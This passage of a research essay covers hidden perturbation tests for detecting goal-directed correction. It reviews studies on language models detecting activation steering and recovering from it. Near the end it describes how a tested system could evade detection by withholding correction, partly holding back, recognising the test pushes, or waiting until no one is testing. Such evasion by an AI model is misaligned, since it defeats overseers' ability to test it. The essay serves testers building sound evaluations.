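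Larger models can do better without training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model produced a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), but zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

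Some of these reports may reflect a general tendency to answer yes after an injection. At one setting, Qwen also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald found more reports of injections than of these unrelated claims at the same settings, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect. Qwen was much worse at identifying the injected concept than at detecting an injection, and three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

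They also found that when the models denied that anything had happened, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this increase. A tester who asks such a model whether it noticed the injection would therefore underestimate what its internal state could reveal.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and had the model choose a position or "none" instead of answering freely. Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. When a concept was injected, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, none trained for this task, chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials. The researchers had selected the injection strengths, layers and concepts that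 gave the highest accuracy, so typical injections would be harder to find.

In the terms of the concealment limit, the Qwen model beat guessing by 0.44 and the Gemma model by 0.54 after a single injection, even if only correct positions count as detections. The Llama model beat guessing by only 0.07, because it also reported a position in 37% of the trials without an injection.

The direction of the injection matters as well as its size. When Zou and colleagues replaced the concepts with random directions of equal size, the models located them less often than chance. Random directions might therefore hide an injection well, but they may also leave the model with less to correct. Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma model also did not report 94% of random vectors. This result is less informative because the model's training included such vectors with "no injection" as the correct answer.

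### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model can also return to its task while researchers are still steering it off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated subject such as body positions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted its answer with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again.

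The largest model restarted and gave a better answer in 3.8% of its 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1% of theirs. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering, so the steering caused the restarts.

These pushes were much larger than noise. McKenzie and colleagues chose strengths at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 without steering. In a separate experiment with ten strengths, successful restarts were most common at a strength slightly below that. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering produced gibberish. But even at the peak, only 1% of about 226 responses, or roughly two, had successful restarts, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

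The model seems to detect the problem mainly from its own text. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. A steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half of the time. The model would then be correcting the error without identifying its cause, which suits a perturbation test well.

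The 3.8%, however, counts only restarts that the model puts into words, so it is not a correction gain. It misses cases where the model drifts back to the subject without comment, and cases where it notices the steering but carries on. The rate also depends heavily on instructions. When the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%.

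### Damping between layers

Part of any return after a perturbation may not require a goal. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed artificial activations through the layers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how the activations' overall size changed. Natural activations generally grow from layer to layer. Artificial ones often shrink at first, but after several layers they grow at nearly the natural rate. The researchers interpret this as a drift back towards the region where natural activations lie.

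They call these regions basins, and the damping resembles the way the aircraft's tail fin straightens its flight. A tester who injects a small push and finds that it has shrunk ten layers later has measured passive return, and needs a baseline before calling it steering.

Unlike the aircraft's baseline, this baseline has to use pushes of the same size as the test, because a large push can move the activation into a different basin, where it stays. Finlayson and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct one strong push at the start of a reply, which made it refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations for the following words stayed in the "refusal" basin. A baseline from pushes of that size would show no return, even if the layers removed most of a small push.

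The study also shows that natural activations are hard to imitate. The researchers drew artificial activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as natural ones, but could still tell the two apart using a simple measure of growth, with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 depending on the model. They detected the difference from outside the models, which may not be able to use it themselves. They also replaced whole activations, and a small addition to a natural one would be harder to detect.

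### Correction and detection at the same strength

To tell whether a hidden test is possible for a system, we need to know both how much the system corrects for a set of pushes and how often it detects those same pushes. The two human studies in the table measure both, but none of the five language-model studies does.

| Study | Correction | Detection | Same pushes at the same sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|
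| Kim and colleagues | Change in the next reach | Yes-or-no answers | Yes, in separate sessions |
| Müller and colleagues | Change in grip | Larger-or-smaller answers | Yes, during the same grasps |
| Rivera and Africa | Resistance to steering, strengths 4 to 32 | Reports of injections, strengths 1 to 8 | No, different vectors and tasks |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Restarts that improve the answer | Not measured separately | No |
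| Finlayson and colleagues | Passive return only | By the researchers, not the model | No |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Not measured | Reports of injections | No |
| Zou and colleagues | Not measured | Choice of position | No |

Rivera and Africa come closest to testing whether noticing a push helps a model correct it. They steered five of their models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, before and after the detection training. If noticing helped, the trained models should have given fewer of those wrong answers. All five gave more, and for Gemma the share rose from 14% to 40%.

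This doesn't prove that detection makes a model easier to steer. At high strengths the untrained models often produced nonsense, which wasn't scored as the wrong answer. The training also damaged the models in other ways. One complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, compared with 1% before training. The safest conclusion is that a model can learn to report a push without learning to resist it.

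These studies didn't match their injections to natural noise either, and it isn't obvious what natural noise would be. Rivera and Africa point out that the same text always produces the same activation in an unmodified model, so their theory treats the variation between different prompts as the noise. But the model has the prompt, so that variation is at least partly predictable, and any injection could in principle stand out. The zero detection rate at strength 0.5 suggests that the trained Gemma model can't distinguish an injection of that strength from the prompt's own effects, or doesn't report the difference.

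A tester may be able to hide a push better in the model's choice of words. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a tester who runs the model can control and record the random numbers. Some picks will lead the text slightly away from its subject, and the tester can check whether later words bring it back. The pushes would exactly replace existing noise, so the model would have nothing unusual to detect. None of the five studies tried this, and the tester would still have to distinguish a return caused by a goal from text's ordinary tendency to stay on its subject.

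A language model that keeps no memory between conversations also can't add up evidence from one conversation to the next, which makes it a weaker watcher. With one push per conversation and η = 0.1, the concealment rule allows pushes of about 0.53σ. If the basic model holds with r = σ, the tester could detect a gain of 0.5 with 80% power in about 88 conversations. The tester loses this advantage if the language model gets access to the transcripts, for example through later training.

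## How to read the result and notice a failed test

The test produces an estimated gain and a standard error. The tester may miss a weak correction or mistake an equipment fault for a correction.

### What "no correction found" rules out

In the test with 2,473 pushes of 0.1σ, the standard error is about 0.2, so the tester reports a pilot only if the estimate exceeds 0.33. If the estimate is exactly zero, the largest gain that the data still allow is

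upper bound = ĝ + 1.645 × standard error = 0 + 1.645 × 0.201 = 0.33

This is a one-sided 95% bound, so it falls below the true gain in only one test in 20. A pilot who cancels almost a third of every deviation could therefore still be flying the aircraft. An estimate of 0.25 would also count as "no correction found", but its bound would be 0.58, so the test could not rule out the gain of 0.5 that the tester was looking for.

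Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all based the claim on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, instead recommend equivalence testing, which swaps the null and alternative hypotheses. The tester assumes that the system corrects with at least the smallest gain that matters, and tries to reject that assumption.

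The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against effects that are too large and one against effects too far below zero. A tester looking for a pilot needs only the first. Running both would take 39% more pushes, by Lakens's formula.

If the smallest gain that matters is 0.5, the 2,473 pushes can lead to three conclusions:

| Estimated gain | Conclusion | Probability in an empty cockpit | Probability with a pilot of gain 0.5 |
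|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | The gain is less than 0.5 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.17 to 0.33 | Undecided | 15% | 15% |
| Above 0.33 | Something corrects the pushes | 5% | 80% |

With more data, the first and last conclusions can both be true. After 10,000 pushes the standard error is 0.1, so an estimate of 0.2 is significantly above zero and significantly below 0.5. Something corrects the pushes, but too weakly to matter by the tester's standard.

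The tester has to set that standard before seeing the data. The upper bound is valid whenever the standard is set, but a tester who hopes to find no steering could see a bound of 0.58 and then decide that only gains above 0.6 count as steering.

Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis for the limit should use the smallest effect that their sample can detect. This is a poor choice for a suspect aircraft, because the harm a pilot can do doesn't depend on how much fuel the tester has. Tomek and colleagues instead choose the limit by working backwards from a consequence. In their example, a drug halves a muscle's force, and the researchers want to know whether acidity is the reason. Acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to weaken the muscle that much, so they could set the limits at 0.1 units in either direction.

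The same reasoning can show that a test is hopeless. Suppose a pilot matters as soon as they can hold the heading to a spread of 5 degrees, which requires a gain of only 0.08. Ruling out a gain of that size would take about 89,000 pushes of 0.1σ, or two months of flying. A hidden test with η = 0.1 would take almost 19 years.

A tester who doesn't trust the Gaussian noise model can get an upper bound on the gain by redrawing the pushes with the random number generator. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026), which covers treatments that researchers switch on and off over time, gives a test for any stated constant effect. For pushes of equal size, the tester assumes a gain, such as 0.4, and adds 0.4 times each push to its response to undo the supposed correction. If the adjusted responses follow the actual pushes more closely than they follow most of the redrawn lists, the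 tester rejects that gain as too high. The smallest gain rejected this way is the upper bound. The test works with small samples, but it assumes that the system corrects every push by the same fraction.

### How much an alarm is worth

Even a sound test can produce mostly false alarms if pilots are rare. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through a medical screening test with the same error rates as the aircraft test, for a condition that about 1% of people have. Applied to 10,000 aircraft, of which 100 have pilots, the figures are:

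- The test detects 80 of the 100 pilots.
- It raises a false alarm in 495 of the 9,900 empty aircraft.
- Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are true.

If half the aircraft had pilots, about 94% of alarms would be true. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* warns that researchers rarely have a valid figure for this prior probability. The tester can instead report that an alarm is 16 times as likely with a pilot of gain 0.5 as without one, and let readers apply their own prior.

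The 14% is an average over strong and weak alarms. An estimate that barely reaches 0.33 is 2.7 times as likely with this pilot as in an empty cockpit, so with a prior of 1% the probability of a pilot is only 2.7%. An estimate of 0.8 is about 900 times as likely, which raises the probability to 90%. The tester should therefore report the estimate as well as the alarm.

The tester can make alarms more reliable by lowering the false-alarm rate or repeating the test. Colquhoun recommends a rate of 0.1%, which would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 80 true ones but require 6,184 pushes per aircraft. If the tester instead repeated the original test on only the 575 aircraft that raised an alarm, about 72% of the second alarms would be true, but the two rounds together would miss 36 of the 100 pilots. Repetition removes only false alarms that arise by chance, because a straightening fin or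 a faulty sensor will usually produce the same alarm again.

A successful test overestimates the gain, but by much less at 80% power than in the one-hour test described earlier. When the test with 2,473 pushes detects a pilot with a gain of 0.5, the average estimate is 0.57. This is 14% too high, which matches Colquhoun's simulations of a test with 78% power. A tester who needs an accurate gain should measure it with new pushes.

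### Testing many variables

A tester who doesn't know what the pilot is controlling might test 20 variables. If the variables are unrelated and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time when the aircraft is empty. EGAP describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. Here, it lowers the rate for each variable to 0.25% and raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 2.81 standard errors.

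To keep 80% power, the tester needs 5,325 pushes of 0.1σ per variable instead of 2,473, slightly more than twice as many. A hidden test takes 4.6 times as long. If the tester makes the correction but still uses only 2,473 pushes, power falls to 37%.

Colquhoun considers Bonferroni's method too harsh and prefers Benjamini and Hochberg's, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Their method has more power when the system controls many of the variables. If the pilot controls only the heading, it adds almost no power, because a single strong result still has to pass nearly the same cut-off. With either method, most alarms can still be false when few aircraft have pilots. With a 5% chance of any false alarm per aircraft and a prior of 1%, only about 14% of the aircraft that raise an alarm have a pilot.

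### Checking the test itself

The tester should start by running the test on systems with known gains. The FDA's drug-trial guidance, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), explains why. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have detected its effect. In fields such as depression, trials often fail to show a benefit even from drugs that work. The guidance therefore recommends adding a third group of patients, who take a drug known to work. The tester's equivalents of that drug and the placebo are an autopilot with a gain of 0.5 and an empty cockpit with the rudder clamped.

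The guidance also warns that careless work tends to hide differences, so researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to be careful. The same is true of a manufacturer that wants its autopilot cleared, so the test on a known corrector is especially important in that case.

One run on a known corrector isn't enough to check the test, because a test with 80% power misses the corrector one time in five. Two misses in a row would happen only 4% of the time if the test were working, so they would suggest a fault. But a hidden test takes 127 hours to repeat. Researchers at the LIGO gravitational-wave observatories solve a similar problem by combining physical and simulated signals. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how operators push a mirror with laser light to imitate a wave, then check whether the analysis finds it. One fast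 search recovered 28 of 34 such signals. The researchers also add simulated signals directly to the recorded data, which is easy to do in large numbers.

A tester can check the calculation by recording the empty aircraft's responses to the pushes and subtracting 0.5·p from each in software. The estimated gain should then be 0.5 higher than before. The tester can repeat this thousands of times, but it doesn't test the tab or the sensors, so the tester still needs a few real runs.

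The tester next checks whether the pushes are hidden by adding them to some records of natural noise, leaving others unchanged, and running the excess-variance test on all of them. The test should beat guessing at which records contain pushes by no more than η. A colleague who doesn't know which records contain pushes should also try other methods, since the pushes may differ from the wind in spectrum or timing. Real wind records that are long enough are scarce, so the tester will have to simulate most records and can't detect a difference that the simulation leaves out.

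To check for crosstalk, the tester shuffles the list of pushes and repeats the whole analysis. Any real gain should disappear, apart from chance variation. Suppose the analysis calculates each response by subtracting the intended push from the total change of heading. If the tab has jammed, no push reached the aircraft, and the subtraction alone produces what looks like a perfect correction, with a gain of 1. The shuffled list also gives a gain of about 1, which reveals the mistake.

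If the pushes drift, the tester should draw new lists from the original generator instead of shuffling. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) obtains an exact test this way, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* applies the same approach to brain recordings.

Shuffling the list of pushes removes the apparent response whether it comes from a real correction or an electrical leak into the rudder sensor, so the tester needs another check for leaks. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth Observing Run* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) describes how LIGO staff inject signals and examine about 5,000 auxiliary channels for any response. They do this to learn which channels can pick up a real gravitational wave, so that they don't mistake the wave for local noise and discard it. A tester could mount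 a spare sensor beside the rudder sensor, attached to nothing that moves. If its readings follow the pushes, the equipment is leaking. The tester can also pair each response with the push that came after it. If the pushes are independent, a clear gain in this pairing points to a leak or a timing error, because no pilot can correct a push before it happens.

Finally, the tester compares early and late data, since both the equipment and the pilot may change. At LIGO's Livingston observatory, the typical distance at which the detector could register a standard neutron-star merger fell by 8% between the second and third parts of the run. The tester should recheck how far the tab turns the nose and how noisy the responses are, because a smaller turn or noisier responses could make a steady pilot appear to stop correcting.

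A change in the pilot's corrections would show up far sooner in the spread of the heading than in the difference in gain between the two halves of the test. That difference has twice the standard error of the overall gain estimate. With 2,473 pushes, a pilot who corrects with a gain of 0.5 in the first half and stops in the second would produce a significant drop only about a third of the time. For 80% power, the tester would need four times as many pushes.

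### When the system may be holding back

A pilot who suspects a test and lets go of the controls gives the same measured gain as an empty cockpit, so a null result is ambiguous even if the test passed every check. But letting go also leaves ordinary disturbances uncorrected, which the tester can watch for.

If a system deals with each disturbance separately, a gain of 0.5 halves every deviation, so the variance of its deviations rises fourfold when it stops correcting. A tester who knows the usual variance needs only about seven independent deviations to notice this with 80% power, whereas measuring the gain takes hundreds or thousands of small pushes. The variance rises more for the aircraft, because uncorrected deviations add up. The variance of its heading quadruples within four minutes, and after an hour the spread has grown from 2.3 degrees to about 16.

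The argument works only while the pushes stay hidden, so that the pilot has to leave gusts uncorrected too.

Gustier weather and withheld correction both make the heading wander more, so the tester needs a way to tell them apart. Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, raise a similar problem for autonomous vehicles, where badly designed tests confuse false sensor readings with wind. In the aircraft model, stronger gusts only widen the heading's swings, whereas weaker correction also makes them last longer. The correlation between the heading in one minute and the next is 1 − g, so it rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the pilot corrects less. The tester can use this correlation to distinguish the two causes only if successive gusts are as independent as before.

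The tester can combine the measured gain with the behaviour of the heading:

| | Heading stays steady | Heading wanders as in an empty aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear gain** | Something is steering | Suspect crosstalk, or a pilot whose target keeps changing |
| **Gain near zero** | The pushes may not reach the system, the pilot may recognise them, or the wind may have dropped | Nothing is steering, or the pilot is holding back |

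A pilot can weaken the test with less loss of heading control by holding back only partly. Reducing the gain from 0.5 to 0.2 widens the spread of the heading from 2.3 degrees to only 3.3, but cuts the power of a test with 2,473 pushes from 80% to 26%. The tester could detect the wider spread with about an hour of heading data if the wind stayed the same. This requires an earlier record for comparison, which doesn't exist if the pilot has held back since the first recorded flight.

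The argument fails if the pilot can tell the pushes from the gusts, for example with a wind gauge or a leaked list of the pushes. A system that handles each disturbance separately could then ignore pushes of 0.1σ and correct everything else, which would raise the variance of its deviations by only 3%. An aircraft pilot would find this harder, because 2,473 uncorrected pushes would typically turn the nose about 10 degrees off course. The pilot would eventually have to correct them to stay on course, and the tester might find the correction by looking at longer delays.

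The argument also fails if the system can tolerate drifting for a while, like the pilot who lets go for an hour and then turns back to north. Holding back through a continuous test of 127 hours would set the pilot back far more, but splitting those hours into short flights may let the pilot recover after each one. A pilot who needs to steer only once, on a day when nobody is testing, can leave the controls alone until then without losing anything.
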